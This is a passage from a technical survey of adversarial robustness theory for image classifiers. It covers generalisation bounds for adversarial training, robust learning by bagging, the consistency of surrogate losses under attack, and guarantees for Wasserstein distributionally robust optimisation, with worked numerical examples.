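| Farnia and colleagues | One-step ℓ2 attack; smooth activations; gradient at least $\kappa$ | $B+\varepsilon$, times the factor above | $\sqrt{h\log(lh)}$ | $l\prod\lVert W_j\rVert_2\sqrt{\sum r_j}$ |
| 2023 PAC-Bayes bound | Worst case; ReLU | $B+\varepsilon$ | $\sqrt{h\log(lh)}$ | $l\prod\lVert W_j\rVert_2\sqrt{\sum r_j}$ |

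### What the bounds give for a real network

This example uses a ReLU network to distinguish two CIFAR-10 classes, with three weight matrices, layers 3,072 units wide, and an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The width in the bound of Xiao and colleagues includes the input layer, so it can't be smaller than 3,072 for CIFAR-10 images. The example assumes 50,000 training images and sets the unstated constants to 1, which is probably generous.

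The product of norms seems to be the main problem, but the margin can cancel it. No input of length up to $B+\varepsilon$ can receive a score above $(B+\varepsilon)\prod M_j$, so no margin can be larger than that. If every training image reached this largest possible margin, the complexity term would be

$$\frac{2h\sqrt{l\log l}}{\sqrt n}\approx50$$

Two error rates can differ by at most 1, so the bound is uninformative for every choice of weights. Lowering the bound to 1 would take about 125 million images, even with the best choice of weights.

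The 2023 PAC-Bayes bound is better but has the same problem. At the largest possible margin, it is about 28 if each layer has stable rank 100, and still about 2.8 if each has stable rank 1, which would make the network close to useless.

Bounds that are too large can still be useful if they correctly predict which networks have a larger gap, but the evidence that these bounds do so is mixed. CIFAR-10 images have length at most 55.4, so replacing $B$ with $B+0.5$ raises the bound by about 1%. For the same weights and margin, the bound is therefore almost the same with and without an attack, although the measured gaps are very different. For the bound to explain this difference, adversarial training would have to produce larger weights or smaller margins.

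Xiao and colleagues report a positive correlation between the weight norm and the robust gap in their experiments. This supports the explanation, but it doesn't show that smaller norms would close the gap. Farnia and colleagues changed the norms directly by limiting each layer's spectral norm during training. For AlexNet on CIFAR-10, this raised test accuracy under their three attacks by 9, 11 and 4 percentage points, and it helped in almost all their other experiments. These networks were small by current standards, and the evaluation used the same gradient attacks as training.

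### Other dependences on depth and dimension

The product of norms isn't inevitable. Kouni (2025), in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks*, studied networks that reconstruct a signal, such as a medical image, from incomplete measurements. Each layer carries out one step of a classical reconstruction algorithm, and all layers share one learned matrix with $N$ rows. Under a one-step ℓ2 attack, the bound on the gap grows roughly as

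$$\sqrt{N\,L\,\log(1+\varepsilon)}$$

where $L$ is the number of layers. Small changes in the matrix can have effects that multiply from layer to layer, but the size of a cover depends on the logarithm of this amplification, which turns the product into a sum. In exchange, the bound depends on the size of the matrix. It also needs a lower limit on the gradient, like that of Farnia and colleagues. In Kouni's experiments, networks with larger $N$ were more robust as attacks grew stronger, even though the bound on their gap is higher. The two can both be true, because the bound limits the gap rather than the error itself.

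For very large classes, an attack may add little because the clean problem is already hard. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) considers all functions with values between −1 and 1 and Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$, under squared loss. The highest and lowest values of such a function within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ are also functions of $x$ with Lipschitz constant at most $\Lambda$. The worst-case loss is the larger of the clean losses of these two functions, so the robust complexity is at most twice the clean one.

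The usual complexity bound is weak in high dimensions. The logarithm of this Lipschitz class's covering number grows as the $d$-th power of the accuracy required, so the bound shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$, and halving it takes $2^d$ times as much data. A guarantee for images therefore needs more structure than a Lipschitz limit, with or without an attack.

More and colleagues also give a lower bound on the gap of an individual model. Let $V$ be the variance of the noise in the targets and $\hat R$ the model's clean training error. The robust gap is at least

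$$V-\big(\sqrt{\hat R}+\Lambda\varepsilon\big)^2$$

No model can have an expected error below $V$ on new data, and a smooth model's training error can't rise much under attack. If $V=0.25$, the training error $\hat R$ is 0 and $\Lambda\varepsilon=0.1$, the robust gap is at least 0.24. This model's clean gap is at least 0.25, so the result shows that fitting noise also causes a robust gap, but it doesn't show that the attack makes the gap larger.

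### When minimising robust training error fails

All the upper bounds above limit the gap for every model in a class at once. For some classes this is impossible, even though ordinary learning is easy.

The usual measure of difficulty for ordinary classification is the VC dimension $v$, the largest number of points that the classifiers in a class can label in every possible way. If $v$ is finite, choosing the classifier with the fewest training errors works, given enough data. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, recounts a 2019 result with Hanneke and Srebro that for some classes with VC dimension 1, no algorithm that must choose a classifier from the class can learn robustly. Minimising the empirical robust error, the robust version of the method above, therefore fails on these classes however much data there is.

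The same 2019 work showed that an algorithm can succeed if it may output a classifier from outside the class, but its guarantee needed a sample size exponential in $v$. The 2026 paper reduces this to linear with a much simpler method, based on bagging:

1. Choose a number $t$ at random between $n/4$ and $n-1$, and keep the first $t$ training examples.
2. Draw $t$ examples from these with replacement.
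3. Find the classifier in the class with the lowest worst-case error on the drawn examples.
4. Repeat many times and classify new inputs by majority vote.

If some classifier in the class has no robust errors, the vote's robust error is at most of order $v/n$, plus a term for the failure probability. The bound holds for any set of perturbations and doesn't depend on the attack norm, the budget or the input dimension. If every classifier in the class has some robust error, a related algorithm achieves robust error within about $\sqrt{v/n}$ of the best classifier's, up to a logarithmic factor.

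Voting helps because an attacker has to fool many classifiers with the same perturbation. Suppose 101 classifiers each have one weak spot near every test image, all in different places. An attacker can fool any single classifier on every image, so each has a robust error of 100%. But no perturbation fools more than one classifier, so the majority vote is always right. Montasser proves that classifiers trained on different random samples behave somewhat like this. For a typical test point, even the most damaging perturbation fools only a small fraction of them.

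The vote needs enough classifiers to represent that fraction accurately for every perturbation at once. This number is proportional to the dual VC dimension $v^*$, which is the VC dimension of the problem with inputs and classifiers swapped. For linear classifiers, $v^*$ is about the same as $v$, but in general it can be as high as $2^{v+1}-1$. This exponential number is sometimes unavoidable. Montasser constructs classes for which any algorithm that runs the minimisation fewer than $v^*$ times has a robust error above 20% with probability at least 1/3, whatever the sample size.

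A single minimisation can fail only when the attacker has unlimited perturbations to choose from. If each input has at most $k$ allowed perturbations, one run is enough with a sample size proportional to $v\log k$, up to logarithmic factors. For the grid of $8^{3072}$ perturbations, $\log k$ is about 6,400. The sample size needed for a single run therefore grows with the dimension, and bagging avoids this growth by running the minimisation more often.

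For neural networks, neither guarantee is practical yet. Both assume that training exactly minimises the worst-case error count, but PGD training only approximates the inner maximum and minimises a different loss. Bagging also repeats all of training, including the search, for every vote, although the repeats can run in parallel. The VC dimension of a large network is typically at least its number of weights, so with millions of weights and 50,000 images, $v/n$ is far above 1.

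## Does a low robust training loss mean few robust errors?

Adversarial training minimises a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy, but users care about how many perturbed inputs the model misclassifies. The surrogate loss may be higher on new data than on the training data. A model whose surrogate loss is low even on new data may still misclassify more perturbed inputs than necessary.

If the loss is close to zero, the second problem goes away. A misclassified input has a margin of at most 0, so its cross-entropy is at least $\log 2\approx0.69$. The robust error rate is therefore at most the robust risk divided by 0.69. For example, a robust cross-entropy of 0.1 on new data allows at most about 14% robust errors. If the robust risk is above 0.69, this bound guarantees nothing. When labels are noisy, or the attacker can make inputs from different classes look the same, no model's loss gets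 near zero, and it is unclear whether the model with the lowest loss also makes the fewest errors.

### How the loss enters the generalisation gap

The general bound on the robust gap depends on the loss in two ways. The Rademacher complexity of the worst-case losses grows with the loss's steepest slope $\Lambda$, and a second term, $3C\sqrt{\log(2/q)/2n}$, grows with the loss's range $C$. The table assumes two classes, margins $m$ between −10 and 10, 50,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%.

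| Loss | Formula | Steepest slope | Range | Range term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp, $\gamma=1$ | $\min(1,\max(0,1-m))$ | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-m)$ | 1 | 11 | 0.20 |
| Cross-entropy (logistic) | $\log(1+e^{-m})$ | 1 | 10 | 0.18 |
| Squared | $(1-m)^2$ | 22 | 121 | 2.2 |

Hinge and cross-entropy are nearly equivalent here. The squared loss is much worse. Without a limit on the margins, its slope and range are unbounded, so the standard bounds for distributionally robust methods also don't apply to it.

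The ramp has the smallest range, but narrowing it to $\gamma=0.1$ makes its slope ten times steeper. It is also flat for negative margins, so gradient descent gets no signal from badly misclassified points. One can still train with cross-entropy and apply the bound to the trained model's ramp loss, because the bound holds for every model in the class.

### Why convex losses can fail under attack

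A surrogate loss is consistent if driving its risk towards its minimum always drives the error rate towards its minimum too. Many convex losses, including hinge and logistic, are consistent without attacks, but *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* proves that no convex margin loss is consistent for every data distribution when there are attacks.

For example, suppose every input is 0, its label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the attacker can move the input by up to 1. A model that always predicts $+1$ is wrong half the time, and no model does better.

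Now take the score $f(x)=0.01x$. The attacker moves the input to −1 when the label is $+1$, giving a score of −0.01, and to 1 when the label is $-1$, giving a score of 0.01, so the model is wrong every time. But its worst-case logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{0.01})\approx0.698$, barely above the minimum of 0.693. Shrinking the slope towards zero brings the loss arbitrarily close to the minimum, while the robust error stays at 100%.

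When both labels are equally likely, a convex loss is lowest on average at a score of zero, and changing the sign of a score near zero hardly changes the loss. The sign doesn't affect the ordinary error rate either, since each prediction is wrong half the time. But if an attacker can change the score's sign by perturbing the input, they can cause an error whichever label occurs.

Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, turned this into a general result about consistency bounds. Such a bound has the form

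$$\text{excess robust error}\ \le\ F(\text{excess surrogate risk})$$

where "excess" means the amount above the best model in the class, $F$ never decreases, and the inequality holds for every model and every distribution. For worst-case convex losses, Zhong proves that $F$ must be at least 1/2 everywhere. Even a model with the lowest possible loss could then have a robust error 50 points above the best.

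The theorem requires that the class contain the zero function and that, for some input, one model in the class be positive at every point the attacker can reach and another be negative at every such point. Ordinary linear classifiers and networks with one hidden layer meet both conditions. The result also covers the sigmoid loss, $1-\tanh(km)$, which isn't convex.

Earlier papers proved a weaker negative result, that these convex losses are not calibrated. Calibration is a condition on the loss at each input separately, and consistency requires it. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) suggests that the poor choice of loss may help explain why robust accuracy is so far below clean accuracy. This is speculative, because one bad distribution is enough to prove the theorem, and the labels in the example above are pure noise. *A Finer Calibration Analysis for Adversarial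 Robustness* (2021) states the negative result for linear models, neural networks and the class of all measurable functions.

### Surrogates with positive bounds

The ramp loss handles the example correctly. With $\gamma=1$, the score $0.01x$ has a worst-case ramp loss of 1 for both labels, while a constant score of 1 has an average loss of 0.5. The ramp loss penalises confident mistakes no more than narrow ones, so keeping the score near zero has no benefit. *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022) shows more generally that shifted odd functions are calibrated. The ramp is one of these because it is antisymmetric around a margin of $\gamma/2$ rather than around zero.

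For linear classifiers whose intercept can be as large as $\gamma$, Zhong proves that the excess robust error is at most the excess robust ramp loss plus the minimisability gap. A similar bound holds for networks with one hidden layer. The minimisability gap is the lowest risk that one model can achieve minus the lowest average loss possible if each input could have its own model. Under attack the gap is usually positive, because nearby inputs may need conflicting scores. Zhong notes that one can't hope to estimate or reduce it.

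Hinge and sigmoid losses also have bounds if no label is too close to a coin flip. If the probability of a positive label is always at least $\beta$ away from 1/2, and the class allows large enough intercepts, the hinge bound is

$$\text{excess robust error}\ \le\ \frac{1+2\beta}{4\beta}\,\big(\text{excess robust hinge loss}+\text{minimisability gap}\big)$$

The factor is 1 for noise-free labels, 3 for $\beta=0.1$ and 25.5 for $\beta=0.01$.

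But clean labels alone don't solve the problem. Suppose half the inputs are at $-1$ with label $-1$, half are at $1$ with label $+1$, and the attacker can move either group onto the other. The score $0.01x$ again has 100% robust error and nearly minimal hinge loss. Either group could have zero loss on its own, but no single model can get the average loss below 1, so the minimisability gap is 1 and the bound is trivial.

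For multi-class classification, Zhong proposes smooth variants of cross-entropy that have consistency bounds under attack. He reports that training with them gave higher clean and robust accuracy than TRADES on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

### Moving the threshold

The failing classifier in the single-input example is easy to repair. If the model predicts $+1$ whenever the score is above −0.02, instead of above 0, the attacker can no longer change the prediction. The robust error drops from 100% to 50%, the lowest possible.

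Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved that such a repair always exists. For the logistic loss, some threshold $t$ satisfies

$$\text{excess robust error of }(f-t)\ \le\ \sqrt{\tfrac32}\,\sqrt{\text{excess robust loss of }f}$$

Here both excesses are relative to the best measurable function. In the example the excess loss is 0.005, so the theorem guarantees a robust error within 8.7 points of the best. Guaranteeing a robust error within one point of the best would require a loss within 0.00007 of the minimum.

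The proof relies on writing the robust convex loss as an integral over all thresholds. The integrand is the robust error, with weights on the two kinds of mistake that depend on the threshold and are equal at zero. If the total excess is small, the thresholds near zero can't all have a large excess, though zero itself can. For $f(x)=0.01x$, only thresholds between −0.01 and 0.01 have a large excess. It is about 0.25 at each of them, and the interval is 0.02 wide, which accounts for the full 0.005.

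Li and Telgarsky's theorem is compatible with the negative theorems. All of them concern guarantees that hold for every distribution, but the negative theorems fix the threshold at zero, while Li and Telgarsky let it depend on the model and the data. Their theorem covers two classes and convex losses with a continuous derivative, which excludes the hinge loss. In practice, one could choose the threshold $t$ on held-out data under attack.

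One can also keep the threshold at zero and restrict the distribution. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) proves that, under reasonable assumptions, a convex loss is consistent for a given distribution if and only if the best robust classifier is unique. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) explains that, for uniqueness, two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier between them is also optimal.

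In the single-input example, "always positive" and "always negative" are both optimal, but a classifier that is positive on only half the line has a robust error of 100%. If 60% of the labels were positive, only "always positive" would be optimal. Minimising the logistic loss would then rule out any score that changes sign within the attacker's reach, because its loss would be at least 0.693, compared with 0.673 for the best constant score.

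Li and Telgarsky also prove that adversarial training of shallow ReLU networks can get arbitrarily close to the optimal robust test error. They assume an exact solution to the inner maximisation, early stopping that keeps the weights near their starting values, and the best threshold.

### A different loss for the attack

Adversarial training uses the same loss to find the perturbation and to update the weights. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, argue that the two steps should use different losses. It makes sense to update the weights by lowering an upper bound on the error count, but an attack that raises an upper bound may not cause any errors. They therefore choose the perturbation to maximise a lower bound on the error count, the reflected cross-entropy $-\log(1+e^{m})$, and update the weights with ordinary cross-entropy.

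With two classes, both losses fall as the margin grows, so the same perturbation maximises both, but their gradients differ. At a margin of 10, ordinary cross-entropy has a slope of 0.00005 and the reflected version has a slope of almost 1, so gradient ascent makes much faster progress with the reflected loss on confidently classified inputs.

This probably explains their results on MNIST zeros and ones. On an undefended network, the error rate under an ℓ2 PGD attack was 0.3% when the attack used the ordinary loss and 25.6% when it used the reflected one. Under the one-step FGSM attack, which uses only the signs of the gradient, the error rate was 23.6% with either loss.

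With more classes, the two losses can have different maximisers. Mianjy and Arora consider class scores of (3, 2, 1) and an attacker who can change them by up to 0.7078 in ℓ2 norm. The change (−0.501, 0.5, 0) gives the second class the highest score, with a cross-entropy of 0.800. The change (−0.51, 0.47, 0.14) gives a higher cross-entropy, 0.806, but leaves the prediction correct because it uses part of the budget on the third class.

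Their theorems cover two-layer networks with leaky ReLU units, which scale negative inputs by a factor $\alpha$ instead of setting them to zero. Training changes only the first layer. The data must be linearly separable with a margin $\mu$ larger than the ℓ2 budget $\varepsilon$. They prove two things:

- If some perturbation makes the network wrong by a large enough amount, PGD on the reflected loss finds one that is nearly as damaging, in a number of steps they bound explicitly.
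- Adversarial training reaches an expected robust error of at most $2a$ after a number of updates of order $1/\big((\mu-\varepsilon)^2a^2\big)$. Each update uses a fresh example, so this is a guarantee for new data.

The result holds for any width and any bounded starting weights, and doesn't require the attack to be exact. With $\mu=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.4$, training with an attack needs roughly 25 times as many examples as training without one. But a linear classifier could classify such data correctly, and the guarantee doesn't cover errors with very small negative margins unless the network is linear.

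Changing the loss made little difference on CIFAR-10. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and 32 attack steps per update, robust accuracy under PGD was 48.94% for ordinary training and 48.83% for the reflected version, which targeted the most likely wrong class.

### When the adversary moves the whole distribution

Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, study a stricter requirement than consistency. For any two models, the one with the lower worst-case loss must also have the lower worst-case error rate. The worst case is taken over all distributions that keep the labels fixed and lie within a Wasserstein budget. They prove that a loss meets this requirement only if it is a positive multiple of the error count, plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy, hinge and even ramp loss do not meet it.

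A model can have a lower loss than another and still make far more errors. Suppose one model classifies every input correctly with a margin of 0.01, which gives a cross-entropy of 0.688. Another misclassifies 99% of inputs with a margin of −0.001 and classifies the other 1% correctly with a very large margin, which gives an average cross-entropy of 0.687. An adversary can barely change these numbers if the scores are constant over wide enough regions. Le and colleagues prove that such pairs of models exist for cross-entropy and many other losses, for every positive budget and every order of the Wasserstein distance.

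Ranking models by loss and by error can give different results even without an attack, so this theorem is mainly a reason not to rank models by their loss. It doesn't show that minimising the loss produces a bad model. Le and colleagues compared eight trained CIFAR-10 networks with a reference network, and highlight one that had both higher robust accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the reference at every order they show.

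They also propose an attack that targets the error rate directly:

1. For each correctly classified image, follow the gradient towards the most likely wrong classes until the prediction changes. Then use bisection to find a misclassified point closer to the original.
2. Solve a linear program that decides how much of each image's probability mass to move, within the shared budget.

Suppose four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10 away from being misclassified, and the budget is 0.02. At order ∞ the adversary can fool the first two. At order 1 the budget limits only the average distance the images are moved, so the adversary can divide a total of 0.08 among them and fool the first three.

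The table gives accuracy in per cent for a robust ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ transport norm and a budget of 8/255. The network's clean accuracy is 84.59%. The columns all use step 2 but take their candidate points from different attacks. W-PGD is the distributional attack of Bai and colleagues.

| Order | New search | W-PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.89 | 18.39 | 18.93 |
| 2 | 25.19 | 31.42 | 34.96 |
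| ∞ | 58.54 | 62.28 | 55.54 |
| Minutes | 4 | 5 | 104 |

W-PGD alone moves all of an image's mass to a single attack point, and at order 2 it reduced accuracy to 46.71%. Step 2 and extra candidate points together lowered accuracy by another 15 points, to 31.42%. The extra points include W-PGD's results at four times the budget and closer misclassified points found by bisection. In a separate comparison across attacks and datasets, adding the bisection points lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points at orders 1 and 2. Replacing W-PGD with the new search lowers the ResNet-18's accuracy by another 6 points. At order 2, the new search gave the lowest accuracy on all 18 networks tested, averaging 29.52% on CIFAR-10 and 17.71% on ImageNet, compared with 33.63% and 24.49% for the next-best attack. AutoAttack remains stronger at order ∞, the ordinary per-image budget. As with any attack, these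 figures are only upper limits on the true robust accuracy.

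## What do distributionally robust methods guarantee on new data?

The worst-case training loss of a distributionally robust method bounds the expected loss on new data if the true distribution is among those the adversary can choose. With $\mathcal D$ for the true distribution and $\hat P$ for the training sample, every model $\theta$ satisfies

$$W_m(\mathcal D,\hat P)\le\varepsilon\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[L]\ \le\ \max_{Q:\ W_m(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb E_Q[L]$$

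This argument doesn't require Rademacher complexity or a limit on the class of models, but it does require a finite cost for changing labels. If labels can't change, no transport plan can turn a sample with 51% cats into a true distribution with 50%, so the distance between them is infinite.

### How large the radius has to be

In *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gao (2020) credits Esfahani and Kuhn with the first guarantee of this kind. They set $\varepsilon$ to the typical distance between a sample of $n$ points and the distribution it was drawn from. This distance shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$ when the data have $d > 2$ dimensions.

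A transport plan has to move all the true distribution's mass onto the training points, and each piece of mass must move at least as far as its nearest training point. In $d$ dimensions, balls of radius $r$ around $n$ points have a total volume proportional to $nr^d$, so $r$ must be at least proportional to $n^{-1/d}$ for the balls to cover a fixed share of the space.

For $d=10$ dimensions and $n=10{,}000$ data points, the radius is $10{,}000^{-1/10}\approx0.40$, ignoring constants. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, a radius this large lets an adversary change the data substantially. Reducing it to 0.01 would take $10^{20}$ points. For CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 dimensions, $n^{-1/d}$ is 0.996 even with 50,000 images.

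The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that this rate is essentially the best possible for the distance itself, but that the guarantee can hold even if the ball doesn't contain the true distribution.

### Why a smaller radius can be enough

The order-1 Wasserstein distance between the true and training distributions is the largest difference between their averages of any function with Lipschitz constant 1. One such function is the distance to the nearest training point, which is zero on the training set and around $n^{-1/d}$ on typical new data. A radius of $n^{-1/d}$ therefore guards against losses that someone could construct only after seeing the sample.

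For a loss chosen in advance, the average over the training data usually differs from the true average by order $1/\sqrt n$. The adversary raises the training loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the typical gradient norm, so a radius proportional to $1/\sqrt n$ can be enough to cover this difference. With 10,000 points, this rate gives 0.01 instead of 0.40. The hard part is proving the result for every model in a class at once.

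Blanchet and colleagues had justified the $1/\sqrt n$ radius differently, as the radius of the smallest ball containing some distribution, not necessarily the true one, for which the parameters that are best under the true distribution are optimal. Gao notes that their general result holds only as $n$ grows to infinity with the dimension fixed. Others had proved the rate for finite samples for linear and kernel models at order 1.

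Gao extended the finite-sample guarantee to general losses. With a radius of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms, the true loss of every model in the class is at most its worst-case training loss plus a remainder of order $1/n$. This also gives a bound for models trained with a sensitivity penalty:

$$\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}[L]\ \le\ \mathbb E_{\hat P}[L]+\frac{c}{\sqrt n}\,V+\tilde O\Big(\frac1n\Big)$$

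Here $V$ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss at order 1 and the root mean square gradient norm at order 2. *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* says its method applies only to those two orders, so the method doesn't cover order ∞, which is ordinary adversarial training.

*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removes the remainder from the guarantee for the order-2 Wasserstein distance. The radius must be at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ and below a limit that hardly depends on $n$. The limit comes from a critical radius at which, for some loss in the class, the adversary can move all the data to the points where that loss is highest, so the worst-case risk no longer depends on the data. The paper proves a similar result for entropy-smoothed methods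 such as Sinkhorn DRO.

| Result | Loss | Possible data points | Error terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao, order 1 | Lipschitz | May be unbounded | Order $1/n$ |
| Gao, order 2 | Lipschitz gradient | May be unbounded | Order $1/n$ |
| An and Gao | Lipschitz | Bounded set | Vanish only as $\varepsilon\to0$ |
| Azizian and colleagues | Bounded and twice differentiable, with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives | Bounded convex set | None |

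The entries for An and Gao are based on descriptions of their work by Azizian and colleagues and by Stefansson and colleagues. Gao's theorem also needs conditions on the true distribution, which in effect rule out heavy tails. According to Stefansson and colleagues, a later result in Le and Malick's *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) also assumes a bounded domain.

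Azizian and colleagues also assume that the mean squared gradient of the loss stays above some positive number for every model in the class, and describe this as common in the field. Without this assumption, the radius needed to cover sampling error can shrink as $n^{-1/4}$ rather than $n^{-1/2}$. Suppose half the data are at 0, where the loss is 0, and half are at 1, where the loss is 1, and the loss is flat around both points. With 10,000 examples, the average training loss has a standard error of 0.005. An order-2 adversary with $\varepsilon=0.01$ can move only about $\varepsilon^2=0.0001$ of the mass from 0 to 1, which raises the average loss by the same amount. Raising it by one standard error takes a radius of about 0.07. A neural network that classifies most inputs with high confidence has a nearly flat loss around them, so the hidden constants may be very large. The assumption also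 excludes any class that contains a constant model.

### Squared loss on unbounded data

In linear regression with residual $r=y-w\cdot x$, the squared loss has slope $2|r|\|w\|_*$ with respect to the input. If the data can lie anywhere, the residual has no upper limit, so the loss is neither bounded nor Lipschitz. Stefansson and colleagues conclude that the general bounds of Gao, of An and Gao, and of Le and Malick don't apply to this loss.

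The objection seems too broad for Gao's order-2 bound, which assumes a Lipschitz gradient rather than a Lipschitz loss. The gradient of the squared loss has a Lipschitz constant of at most $2\|w\|_*^2$, so bounding the weights is enough to satisfy this assumption, and Gao names quadratic losses as a reason to use order 2. The objection does hold for Gao's order-1 result and for every theorem that requires a bounded domain.

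Stefansson and colleagues cite another general bound, from 2026, that could apply to linear regression. It shrinks only as $n^{-1/(2m)}$, which is $n^{-1/4}$ at order $m = 2$. Their own bounds for linear regression shrink faster but cover only the training inputs.

### Ordinary risk and robust risk

As in the kernel method, a radius that shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ can't protect against an attacker with a fixed budget. A guarantee on robust risk has to cover the worst distribution near the true one, not just the true one.

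The covering argument extends to this case by the triangle inequality. If the sample is within $\varepsilon_n$ of the true distribution, a ball of radius $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_n$ around the sample contains the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around the true distribution. But in ten dimensions with 10,000 examples, $\varepsilon_n$ is about 0.40, so the model would have to train against a far stronger adversary than it will face.

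The theorem of Azizian and colleagues needs a much smaller addition to the training radius. Training with radius $\varepsilon$ bounds the loss under every distribution within $\sqrt{\varepsilon(\varepsilon-\varepsilon_n)}$ of the true one, where $\varepsilon_n$ is now of order $1/\sqrt n$. If $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\varepsilon_n=0.05$, the guarantee covers distributions up to 0.47 away. These include any distribution produced by moving each image by up to 0.47 in ℓ2 norm, though the bound may be well above the loss under such attacks.

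### Guarantees at a fixed budget

Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, study robust risk at a fixed budget directly. Suppose training gets within $a$ of the lowest possible worst-case training risk, and losses are between 0 and $C$. Then with probability at least $1-q$, the trained model's true worst-case risk exceeds the best in the class by less than

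$$4D_n+a+C\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/q)}{n}},\qquad D_n=\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_0^C\sqrt{\log N(u)}\;du$$

Here $N(u)$ bounds the number of functions needed to approximate every penalised worst-case loss to within $u$ at every input. The bound doesn't depend on the radius of the ball, whereas an earlier fixed-radius bound by Lee and Raginsky breaks down as the radius goes to zero.

The theorem requires losses that are Lipschitz in the input, with the same constant for every loss in the class, and a transport cost that is bounded wherever it is finite. It covers Wasserstein distances of finite order above 1 on bounded inputs, the hard per-image budget of PGD training, and soft budgets. A soft budget assigns zero transport cost to moving an image by up to $\delta$ and a cost of $\psi(t-\delta)$ to a longer move of length $t$. Soft budgets had improved robustness in earlier experiments, but no previous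 guarantee covered them.

The main difficulty in the proof is the multiplier $\lambda$ from Wasserstein duality, which can be any positive number. Birrell and Shen show that when $\lambda$ is large, the adversary behaves almost as if $\delta$ were a hard limit. For $\psi(t)=\alpha t^2$ and a loss with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, the penalised worst-case loss is within $\Lambda^2/(4\alpha\lambda)$ of the hard-budget one. The proof then has to treat only a limited range of multipliers separately. For this $\psi$, the multiplier adds about as much complexity as two extra model parameters, so robust training barely weakens the bound.

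The bound is still not useful for a large network. With 50,000 examples and $C=1$, the last term is 0.011 at 95% confidence. But for a network with a million weights, the usual estimate of $\log N(u)$ is at least a million times $\log(1/u)$, which makes $4D_n$ about 190. Robustness adds little to this number because the bound for ordinary training, calculated the same way, is already far too large.

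Birrell and Shen also cover an adversary that reweights the training examples and then moves them. Its budget limits the sum of an $f$-divergence, which measures how much the weights have changed, and the transport cost. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, each example's weight is proportional to $e^{L_\lambda/\lambda}$, where $L_\lambda$ is its penalised worst-case loss, so training concentrates on the examples that are easiest to attack. At $\lambda=2$, two examples with penalised losses of 1 and 3 get 27% and 73% of the weight.

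Their theorem for this adversary applies only to classification, and its failure probability includes a term for each class $y$:

$$\sum_y e^{-2n(p_y-p_0)^2}$$

where $p_y$ is the class's probability and $p_0$ is a constant below the smallest of these. For ten equally common classes and 50,000 images, the sum is negligible. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images, and if the classes are equally common the sum is above 70 for every allowed $p_0$, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A sharper estimate of how often a sample underrepresents a class would probably fix this.

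### Central limit theorems for adversarial training

*Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (Kim and Kwon, September 2026) proves two central limit theorems for the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can achieve. These theorems describe how an estimate of that risk varies from sample to sample, which an upper bound does not. The classifier can be any measurable function that outputs class probabilities, and the loss is one minus the probability given to the correct class. The adversary can move inputs any distance but incurs a transport penalty, such as $(\text{distance}/\varepsilon)^k$ with $k>1$.

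As $k$ grows, this penalty approaches the usual hard budget, but the theorems don't cover the hard budget itself. The problem is that with a hard budget, a tiny change in the data can make the risk jump, as an example from Kim and Kwon shows. Three equally likely classes each have one point, at $(0,1)$, $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and the attacker has an ℓ1 budget of 1. The attacker can move all three points to the origin, so even the best classifier is wrong two thirds of the time. If the third point is even slightly further left, the attacker can no longer make that class look like either of the others, and the lowest risk drops to one third.

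For the softer penalties, let $\hat R^*$ be the lowest adversarial risk on a sample of size $n$. The first theorem states that

$$\sqrt n\,\big(\hat R^*-\mathbb E[\hat R^*]\big)\ \longrightarrow\ \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the optimal dual potential, a function that solves the adversary's transport problem in dual form. If $\sigma=0.4$, for example, samples of 10,000 points give risks with a standard deviation of about 0.004. The potential must be unique. Kim and Kwon prove this for two classes with continuous densities and connected supports, except in a degenerate case.

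The limit is centred on the average result for samples of that size, not on the true risk, so a small standard deviation doesn't rule out a large bias. The second theorem is centred on the true risk of a modified problem, in which random noise blurs both the sample and the true distribution.

Kim and Kwon also bound how much the classifier that is optimal on the sample loses under the true distribution. Its excess adversarial risk is at most a constant times the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the two. For data with a finite third moment in three or more dimensions, the expected excess is at most

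$$20\,d\,\max(2,L_c)\,M_3\,n^{-1/d}$$

where $L_c$ depends on the transport cost and $M_3$ measures the size of the inputs. With $d=10$, $n=10{,}000$ and $M_3=1$, this is at least 159, although the risk itself can't exceed 1. Bringing the bound down to 1 would take about $10^{26}$ examples.

The slow rate returns because the class is unrestricted, so the classifier can adapt to every detail of the sample. If the data are bounded and lie near a lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension determines the rate instead. This may help with images, which fill only a small part of pixel space.

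### Concave certificates

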